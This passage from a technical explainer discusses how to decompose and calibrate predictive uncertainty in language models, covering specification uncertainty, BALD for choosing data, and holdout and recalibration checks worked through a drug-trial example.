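Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide predictive uncertainty into three parts instead of two. Specification uncertainty is how much the loss of the best possible prediction would be expected to fall if the user's meaning became known. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain even then. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from using the actual model instead of the best possible one. High specification uncertainty suggests asking the user what they meant, high residual aleatoric uncertainty suggests declining to answer, and high epistemic uncertainty suggests improving the model.

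They tested whether the parts could identify incomplete questions. On 1,000 questions in complete and damaged versions, specification uncertainty was higher for a damaged question than for a complete one 77 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the models used. On a collection of naturally ambiguous questions, the figure was 60 to 67 percent, while total uncertainty did little better than guessing. With a mixed group of models, the advantage on the damaged questions was small: specification uncertainty scored 79 percent, against 78 percent for total uncertainty calculated without any clarifications.

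The three-part split doesn't replace sampled paths, because Vashurin and colleagues estimate the epistemic part from differences between models or between settings of the weights. With one fixed model, that estimate is zero. The drug company's uncertainty about success rates would then fall into one of the other two parts, even though data from more patients could reduce it.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that the source of uncertainty may not matter to a forecaster who must decide immediately and can't gather more information. Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful when someone can choose between collecting data, asking a question and stopping.

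### Choosing data with an uncalibrated measure

A measure can be inaccurate and still help with that choice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines BALD, a standard score for choosing the next data point to collect. BALD equals the mutual information in the entropy decomposition. In simple models with known answers, it was often a poor estimate of how much a model's predictive entropy would fall in the long run. In some experiments, even the total entropy was a better estimate. Yet models learned faster when researchers chose data by BALD than by total entropy.

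The suggested reason is that BALD tracks what the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation, which is what people who collect data in small batches need to know. Ranking is also easier than measurement, because the order stays the same even if every estimate is half its true size. Similarly, in Wang and Holmes's translation experiment, their measure helped to choose which sentences should get more examples even though it was not an exact posterior variance.

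This defence holds only if the errors don't change the order much, and the measure helped little with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the worst-calibrated model in that experiment. It also doesn't cover decisions that depend on the size of the uncertainty. A company can use a ranking to choose which of ten medicines to study further, but it needs the actual number to decide whether 50 more patients are worth their cost. If the estimate is half the true size, the company could stop too early.

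### Checks against real outcomes

The simplest check is to hold back real data. The drug company could put 25 of its records in the prompt and calculate the log loss of the model's predictions for the other 25. It should compare this with the log loss of a simple rule, such as the flat-prior rule for each medicine. This check can expose a model that is confidently wrong, which sampling alone can't do. But the share of recoveries among 25 patients has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so one trial would reveal only large errors.

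Testing the epistemic part takes several data sets. For each past trial of a single medicine, the company could:

1. put the first 25 outcomes in the prompt and generate paths of 25 imagined patients;
2. record the mean and standard deviation of the share who recover across paths;
3. subtract this mean from the share among the next 25 real patients, divide by the standard deviation and square the result;
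4. average the squares over all the trials.

The average should be close to 1. The raw spread is the right measure, without the correction for short paths, because chance affects the real patients' outcomes as much as the imagined ones'. If about half the patients recover and the model treats imagined patients as independent, and so has no epistemic uncertainty, the average would be about 1.9. With 30 past trials, a sound model's average would usually fall between 0.5 and 1.5, so the test could detect this failure.

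A user can also compare how much real and imagined examples change the model's prediction. If 25 real records typically change the estimated success rate by 15 percentage points and 25 imagined ones change it by only 5, the model underestimates how much it will learn from real data. Jesson and colleagues' predictive check is related, but it tests whether real examples look like the model's own rather than whether they have the same effect.

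Once enough past cases show a consistent error, the user can recalibrate. If the intervals are too narrow, the user could widen them until 95 percent contain the true value. In Wang and colleagues' example, where the variance is half the correct value, multiplying the width by 1.41 would be enough. The correction is valid for a new trial only if that trial resembles the old ones.

Correcting the final interval is safer than correcting each prediction along the path. Suppose that, in past cases, events the model gave a probability of 2/3 happened 80 percent of the time, and a correction based on this moves all predictions away from 1/2. For the flat-prior rule after three heads in four tosses, the corrected prediction is 0.80. After one more toss, it is 0.86 or 0.64, with an expected value of 0.82 rather than 0.80. The correction improves the single prediction but breaks the martingale property,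 on which the split depends.
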